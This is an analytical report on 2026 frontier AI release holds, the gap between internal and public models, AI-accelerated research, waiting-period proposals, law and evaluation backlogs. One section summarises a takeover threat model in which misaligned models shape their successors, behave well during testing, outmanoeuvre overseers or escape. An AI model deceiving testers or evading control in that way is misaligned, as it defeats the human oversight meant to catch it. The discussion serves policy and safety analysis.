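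Nolan's headline has some basis, because Anthropic also paused releases. In a separate passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough, and that this delayed some launches. He gave no dates or model names in that passage. Amodei also wrote, again without dates, that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

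| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Security of the model weights, and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Unknown |
| Full internal deployment of one model | More testing and stronger monitoring | Unknown |

Pausing releases widens the internal–public gap, while restricting internal use narrows it, at least if we count only models that staff can freely use. Postponing pretraining slows the lab's own progress. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment, which has the same effect.

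The release pause has no end date and is meant to last until the classifiers improve. Pretraining is due to start in January, though Amodei said Anthropic could postpone it again if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but Amodei would be taking a risk by describing routine scheduling as a safety measure, because his staff would know the truth.

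### Government orders, safety decisions and commercial reasons

| Hold | Who decided | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Never released; Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| Fable 5 | US government, by export controls | 12 June | 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June | 9 July |
| Anthropic's release pause | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |

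The longest hold with known dates was one a developer chose for itself. Both government interventions were shorter than the 30 days the executive order allows for early government access, and both came before officials had finished designing the framework the order called for. Axios described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. The summer holds are therefore weak evidence about how long a settled government process would take.

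No company gave a commercial reason for any of these holds, but a company with such a reason would rarely state it. In the spring, some outside observers suspected, based on guesses about the model's size, that Mythos was too large for Anthropic to serve to everyone with the chips it had. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to pay for it with usage credits. These terms are consistent with that suspicion and suggest that Fable 5 was expensive to serve, but they don't suggest that the expense delayed it.

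Developers may also have held models back because competitors can train their own models on a public model's answers or use it in their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing a model, and mentions that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. There is no direct evidence that this concern prompted any of the 2026 holds.

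A pause doesn't necessarily cost the developer money, either. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delays, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. She also noted that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. Safety may still have been the real reason for the delays, but the company also benefited from them.

### The main releases since early 2025

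The next table lists every model that raised the public frontier from early 2025 to June 2026, the models that were held back, Anthropic's Opus models up to July 2026, and the leading models of the autumn. Scores up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI. The last two columns compare each model with its developer's best earlier public model and with the best earlier public model from any developer. A negative number means the new model scored lower.

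| Model | First known internal use | Limited access | Public release | ECI | Over developer's best | Over public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | +8.4 | +2.0 |
| o3 | By 20 Dec 2024 | Unknown | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Unknown | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | +1.2 | −4.0 |
| o3-pro | Unknown | Unknown | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
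| Claude Opus 4.1 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 Aug 2025 | 144.4 | +1.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | Unknown | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | +7.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | Unknown | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | +4.8 | +2.0 |
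| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | +5.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Unknown | Unknown | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 Feb 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | Never | Unknown | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unknown | Unknown | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | +1.0 | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
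| Claude Opus 4.8 | Unknown | Unknown | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | +1.8 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | 26 Jun 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.1 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | By Sep 2026 | 166 | About +4 | At most +3.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | Unknown | By autumn 2026 | 164 | Unknown | Unknown |
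| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unknown | Unknown | By 23 Oct 2026 | Level with GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Nov 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain than the decimals suggest. The 90% confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) and Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) overlap, so Fable 5 may not have raised the frontier. Epoch AI's scores for old models can also change when new test results are added. In an earlier fit, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro 157.7, a jump of 1.6 points, which is about half the jump in the table.

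Fable 5 was a large jump for Anthropic but a small one for the overall public frontier. Anthropic's best public model improved by 4.8 points in the 12 days after Opus 4.8. Its flagship models had been improving at about 15 points a year since Opus 4.5, a rate that would have added half a point in 12 days. For someone who used only Anthropic's models, that was a discontinuity. The overall public frontier rose by 0.8 points in 47 days, less than the 1.8 points expected from its trend.

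### Did jumps change after April 2026?

The public frontier rose about as often, and by about as much each time, after March 2026 as before. It rose nine times between OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 and its release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. On average, these steps came 49 days apart and were worth 1.8 points each. The frontier rose twice more by the end of June, with GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, in steps that came 48 days apart on average and were worth 2.0 points each.

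The next rise in the frontier took longer. None of the July releases in the table passed Fable 5. If no other model passed it before GPT-6 Astra, which arrived by September, the frontier stayed flat for roughly three months and then rose by 3.5 points, in line with a trend of 14 points a year. If Fable 5.1 or another model passed it first, the interval was shorter and the jump smaller. In either case, none of the dated holds explains the gap, because Fable 5 was already back by 1 July and GPT-5.6 wouldn't have raised the frontier no matter when it was released.

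Developers also did not settle into releasing fewer models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, wrote in November that Google was still speeding up its releases and that Gemini 4 Neon was a small improvement over Gemini 4 Carbon.

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence here. It includes only two precisely dated steps after April, and only one of them, Fable 5, came from a line of models known to have been held back. The frontier was also rising faster, at about 15 points a year in the six months after December 2025, up from about 12.6 points a year over the previous twelve months. Even with the same time between releases, that acceleration alone would make jumps about a fifth larger.

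Selection bias is harder to fix, because more data would not remove it. Developers and officials held back the models that worried them most, which tended to be the ones that had improved most. Meta and xAI also released new models in the week GPT-5.6 came out, with no known hold, and these scored about seven points lower than GPT-5.6. If held models make larger jumps than other models, the holds may be a result of the jumps rather than their cause.

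When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it calculated on its own version of the ECI that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above. The jump therefore existed inside the lab before the public hold began. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, its customers would have seen a large jump then instead of in June.

Those figures also allow a rough guess at how the hold affected the public frontier, but Mythos Preview's score is too uncertain to show whether the hold made the largest jump bigger or smaller. The figures put Mythos Preview about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7, or at roughly 160.4 if Anthropic's points are worth the same as Epoch AI's. In that case, a public release on 7 April would have raised the frontier by 1.9 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro would have added 1.3 two weeks later. With the hold, the frontier rose by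 all 3.2 points when GPT-5.5 Pro was released. But if Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, releasing it in April would have caused a single jump of 3.9 points, so the hold made the largest jump smaller.

### How far ahead are the labs' own models?

Labs rarely say when they froze a model, so each estimate of the gap between internal and public models starts from whatever date is known. This makes the estimates hard to compare.

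| Model | Counted from | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announcement, 14 Feb 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 days |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 days |
| Mythos, released as Fable 5 | First internal use, 24 Feb 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | 105 days |

The seven months for GPT-4 include all of its post-training, when the model was still unfinished. The figure for Mythos starts when staff first used the model, so a count from the end of pretraining would be longer. That figure is also only right if Fable 5 is essentially the model from February, and Anthropic may have improved it a good deal in between. These numbers give no evidence that the public waits longer than it used to. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nearly nine months because it feared misuse, well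 before governments took an interest.

Rival releases also limit how long a held-back model can stay ahead of public ones. By the rough estimates above, Mythos Preview was between two and four points ahead of the best public model when Anthropic announced it. GPT-5.5 Pro closed most or all of that gap 16 days later. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

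In hacking, the lead lasted longer. At the end of June, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, even though the two companies' best models were nearly level on the ECI. Fable 5's safeguards kept most of that ability from the public. GPT-6 Astra is the first public model known to have made a comparable advance. OpenAI judged that it reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without its usual safeguards, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement may be larger, because 100% is the highest possible score.

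The capability gap may not have shrunk, even where the delay before release has. When GPT-4 came out, the frontier was rising by about 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month wait amounted to about 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5 amounted to about 4 points.

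## What happens inside the lab while a model waits?

A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it to build the successor, and can use the chips that would have served it to customers for other work. Both speed up the lab's progress. But the developer also loses the model's sales and whatever it would have learned from users, which slows progress.

A developer would use its best model for research whether or not customers had it too, so the hold doesn't cause the research help. The hold only keeps rivals from using the model as well. But when research is faster, each month of delay leaves the public further behind. If AI doubles the lab's pace, the same delay leaves the public twice as many points behind.

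### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Its model Claude "led" 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

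If Claude took over 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, which is about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps people with the rest, or lower, because experiments also have to wait for chips.

Researchers disagreed widely in April about how much a fourfold gain in staff productivity from Claude Mythos Preview would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

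METR tried to measure the result directly by reviewing Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one. The overall estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

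In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By early November, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of research speed due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

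The August report also described "Model 2", which Anthropic uses for research and does not intend to release. Staff use it heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web put it about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars, and noted that it had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. Model 2 is therefore part of the gap between internal and public models, even though it is not waiting for review.

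### Computing power, revenue and feedback

A hold probably frees less computing power than it seems to, since customers go on using the older models. In an invented example of a lab's accounts, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) assigns 19% of computing power to serving customers and 64% to capabilities research. If the lab stopped serving customers and gave their share to research, research would have about 30% more computing power. A hold on one model frees only the extra computing power that serving it would have required. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic rationed when it returned in July, that could have been a large amount, but still less than the full share used to serve customers.

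A developer could also use the freed computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety research delays new capabilities if it takes computing power from capability research, but not if it takes it only from customers. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and extra safety research that is concentrated early and takes computing power only from customers lowers it to 51%. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the comparison shows why it matters how a lab uses the computing power that a hold frees.

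Lost revenue takes longer to affect a lab. A lab that sells less for two months still has its chips, so the loss mainly affects what it can buy or borrow later. Investors may not even punish the lab, as the rise in Anthropic's shares in November showed. A year-long hold would be more serious for a company that depends on outside money to expand.

The value of user feedback is the least certain part. Developers can train on records of how customers used a model, and customers find faults that staff miss. The AI Futures Project takes training on customer data seriously enough that one of the limits it proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* would forbid it. But nobody has published an estimate of how much a few months without user feedback slows a lab, and trusted partners can supply some of it during a hold.

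If the hold lasts a month or two, all these effects are probably small compared with the help the lab gets from using the model at all. It isn't clear whether together they speed the lab up or slow it down.

### Would labs keep research models to themselves anyway?

Some researchers expect a large gap between internal and public models even without review. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty clearly addressed whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company. In a separate, broader count, 17 of all 25 expected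 labs or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

The most common reason given for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Scarce computing power came up in 10 interviews. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in salaries, which would make research a better use of chips than selling access. The spread of capabilities through misuse or copying came up in 6. Interviewees also gave reasons why labs might not keep models secret. The need for revenue and investment came up in 10 interviews, with one startup founder saying that holding a model back is expensive, and in 7 interviewees suggested that governments would step in to prevent secrecy.

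The sample is small. Only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, and they may have thought about the subject more than most. Events since then fit both views, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sold models clearly useful for AI research, while Anthropic has kept Model 2 in-house. If the first group is right about future models, shortening reviews would close only part of the gap, because the developer would have its own reasons to wait.

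### The case against delaying release alone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that nobody should delay a public release without also slowing development and internal use. Its main worry is AI takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people who control them, seize power over everyone else.

Suppose a lab uses one model to automate the research that produces a stronger successor. The earlier model could shape the successor's goals. If the earlier model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, testing the successor just before release may be too late, even if the successor would cause a catastrophe only after release. In *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, a model called Agent-4 automates all AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December of that year, company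 and government leaders already defer to Agent-5, so a safety test before a later release would come far too late.

The group doubts that such a test would work anyway. A very capable misaligned model might behave well during testing, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competition would push the lab to release such a useful model. The model might also escape, or someone might steal and deploy it.

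All this shows that release review is not enough, but not that it does harm. To argue that it does harm, the AI Futures Project points to the effects of a large gap between internal and public models. A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, outside safety researchers have weaker models to study and work with, and neither the public nor the government sees clearly what is coming. The group thinks that giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release.

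The first part of the argument applies more to future models than to those held back in 2026. In August, Claude was not doing any part of Anthropic's research with full autonomy, so it was not yet building its successor on its own. But the share of the work it led had risen from 1% to 26% in five months, so labs may not have long to settle the question. The harms of the gap do not depend on full automation and already apply. The group calls its recommendation tentative and is "far from confident" that policies that delay releases do more harm than good.

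### Misuse, safeguards and copying

The best reply is that holding a model back reduces misuse immediately. Criminals can't use a model that only the lab and its partners have, and defenders get time to repair their systems. The AI Futures Project accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also suggests that the best way to prevent catastrophic misuse over a somewhat longer period might be to keep public models well behind the frontier permanently. That would take discipline and cost the labs a great deal of money, and society could be less prepared for a sudden jump later.

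How long a model needs to wait depends on the danger. The group suggests that attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to selected partners, which shows that a developer can also hold back one ability and release the rest. Where that works, the risk of misuse justifies better safeguards more than a long delay.

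Another reason to wait is that safeguards take time to build, and Anthropic gave this reason for its latest release pause. The internal model can help in the meantime. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But if training continues at full speed, the safeguards team soon has to start again on a stronger model. KSL reported that safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. The company called the figure conservative because it counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally. Even so, most of the research done while models waited went toward making the next model more capable.

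If a lab cares about the speed of the whole field, its strongest reason to hold a model back is probably that releasing it speeds up everyone behind the leader. Rivals can train on the model's answers (distillation) or use the model in their own research. The AI Futures Project guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback.

Theft is a weaker reason to hold a model back, because its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are on the lab's computers from the day training ends and can be stolen before release. Only security protects against theft, though a hold does keep people from copying the model's answers.

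A hold might also help indirectly, as a first step towards slowing development. Anthropic's November measures combined a release pause with a delay to pretraining and a limit on internal research use. These measures partly met the AI Futures Project's condition, though the group considered them far too small.

### Waiting periods for internal research

A different kind of rule would let a lab finish a model but bar it, for a set time, from using that model to build the next one. Amodei proposes that legislation include such a "waiting period", initially 60 to 90 days, for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could extend it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

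Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. The company will not use a model "that advances the frontier" for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it, according to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Parekh notes that safety and security staff can still use the model. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Häggström finds the offer wholly inadequate because, if a dangerous level of AI were six generations of Claude away, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

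In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests a much longer delay. Labs would have to wait a minimum of perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get the model before the lab could use it for research, which the group calls a "negative internal–public gap".

Whether that happens depends on the length of the review as well as the wait. Suppose, for example, that a waiting period had started with Mythos's first internal use on 24 February, and that Fable 5, released on 9 June, was essentially the same model.

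| Waiting period | Research use could begin | Compared with the public release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 February | 105 days earlier |
| 14 days | 10 March | 91 days earlier |
| 60 days | 25 April | 45 days earlier |
| 90 days | 25 May | 15 days earlier |
| Nine months | 24 November | 168 days later |

A 60-day wait would give the public access first only if the model were released less than 60 days after training ended. A long review can delay release past that point, which removes one of the main reasons for a waiting period.

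These rules also need someone to decide what counts as AI research. Designing a new training method clearly counts, but repairing the company's general software is a less clear case, because it also saves time for the people who train the next model. The AI Futures Project would give auditors access to records of what the models do. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, though it worries that labs could abuse the exemptions. A lab could also improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was a significant advance.

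### How much time would a wait buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the 14-day rule assume it stays in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

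| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The two sets of results also come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

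The delays are modest because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the lab keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the one from two months ago makes it 1.8 times as fast. A lab limited to the older model keeps 90% of its pace and loses about five weeks of progress over a year. If the older model made research only 1.5 times as fast, the lab would keep 75% of its pace and lose three months. A wait therefore slows research more when models improve quickly. The losses can add up to more than the wait itself because the lab builds every later model with older tools.

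Sceptics therefore also have less to fear from the rule. If AI adds little to research, as the bottom of METR's range would suggest, the lab loses almost nothing by waiting. If AI adds a lot, the rule slows progress when it is fastest.

Delaying a training run has a much smaller effect in the same model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, with other research continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Limits on computing power have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of runaway AI progress by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge such caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would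 ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait would provide only a few months of that time.

### What the law covers

Most current rules apply when a developer releases a model, so internal use gets much less scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but its duties for them are tied to the EU market, so a model that never leaves the lab may be exempt. California's Senate Bill 53 also ties its required report to public release. That requirement covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

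The California law applies to some internal use. Large developers must address it in their safety frameworks and regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments of its catastrophic risks. But they don't have to wait before using a new model for research. The federal executive order doesn't limit internal use either.

The export controls on Fable 5 were the strictest federal action of 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that they may have delayed internal use as well as public access. Any delay to internal use was probably unintended, and the controls did not stop Anthropic from developing its next models.

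Making developers liable for harm, another common proposal, could widen the imbalance. The AI Futures Project worries that a company would delay public releases to avoid lawsuits but keep using its models internally, where they cause no direct harm to outsiders.

Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would give the government the power to block internal training and use as well as releases. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risks. For now, Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as its employees.

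## Why do evaluation backlogs form?

Developers may have to wait even when reviewers have enough capacity for every model they receive. In the staircase, versions arrived at regular intervals and every review took the same time, so versions waited only if a review took longer than the interval. Real submissions bunch together, and some reviews take much longer than others. Reviewers can clear the work left over from a busy week only in a quiet one, and they have few quiet weeks if they are almost fully occupied.

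### Waits near full capacity

Let λ be the average number of submissions a month and μ the number the reviewers could complete if they never ran out of work. If submissions arrive at random, the mean wait before a review starts is

λ/(μ(μ − λ))

If developers submit 2.5 models a month and reviewers can review 3, the mean wait is 1.67 months. Doubling the capacity to 6 cuts the mean wait to 0.12 months, or less than four days.

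If reviewers can handle 3 submissions a month, they are busy 83% of the time, and an average of five submissions are already waiting or under review when a new one arrives. Each takes about a third of a month to review, so the average wait is 1.67 months. If reviewers can handle 6 a month, an average of only 0.7 submissions are ahead of a new one, and each takes half as long to review.

| Submissions a month (capacity for 3) | Share of time reviewers are busy | Mean wait in months |
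|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 2.8 | 93% | 4.67 |
| 2.9 | 97% | 9.67 |

Increasing submissions by only 12%, from 2.5 to 2.8 a month, nearly triples the wait. At 3 a month, the queue grows without limit. Individual waits also vary a lot. At 2.5 submissions a month, one in six models doesn't wait, while nearly one in five waits more than three months.

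The formula assumes that developers submit independently, that one team reviews one model at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly ten days, the mean wait would be half as long. The formula gives a long-run average. When the team is working near capacity, waits take years to settle to that average, and developers change their release plans much faster. The formula is therefore a better guide to how steeply waits rise than to how long any real agency would keep a model.

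The assumption of independence is probably the most misleading, because rivals often release models in the same weeks. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Models that come out on the same day probably need testers at about the same time. If three models arrive ten days apart and each review takes ten days, none waits. If all three arrive on the same day, one waits ten days and another twenty. In the random queue, if models arrive in pairs but the monthly average stays at 2.5, the mean wait rises from 1.67 to 2.67 months.

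Short waits therefore require reviewers who are often free. If they can review 6 submissions a month and only 2.5 arrive, they are busy 42% of the time. They could spend the rest of their time building new tests, but a legislature looking for savings might see only an underused team.

### When the release doesn't wait

A shortage of reviewers makes developers wait only if a model can't be released until its review is finished. Suppose five models arrive in a month when the reviewers have time for three full reviews. If releases must wait for review, two models are still in the queue at the end of the month. If all five launch on schedule, the reviewers can give each one three-fifths of a full review, or test three and skip two. There is then no visible backlog, but the models get less testing. Drug regulators with deadlines face the same choice between delaying a decision and reviewing less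 thoroughly.

American review of AI models currently works more like the second case, because it is voluntary and the agencies can't extend their 30 days of early access when too many models arrive at once.

A rushed test that gives a model little computing power is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to indicate one the model lacks. AISI found that letting an AI agent use more computing power during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Working with the security company Irregular, it also found that evaluators need to allow large amounts of computing power to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

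Public information on testing times is patchy. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the cases in which a developer or evaluator had disclosed how long testing took. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with spot checks.

| Model | Public release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
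| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
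| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI; CAISI | Three working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, so these figures may not be typical. Some describe how long evaluators had access, and others how long they worked. The evaluators may also have tested an earlier version than the one the public received.

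Most of these periods are far shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks (about 20 business days) before its release, but spent three weeks evaluating it. Some periods have lengthened and others have shortened. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1, while AISI's time with Anthropic's Opus models fell from eight days to three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first copy of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

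In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also said they often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

Such short periods could result from too few testers or from developers handing over models too late. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed to developers' control over access, telling Axios that companies share unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, hiring more testers would allow more tests to run at once but wouldn't provide more days or a higher usage limit.

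### What the government testers have

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which would make AISI's about $80 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it adds part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to CAISI's regular funding.

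IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a basic version of its work and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the present budget is too small for CAISI to assess models systematically and calls for at least $100 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, also said it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

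The budget also limits CAISI's staff. IFP assumes that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overhead, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else. AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency has filled in since.

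| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About $80 million (from the ratio) |
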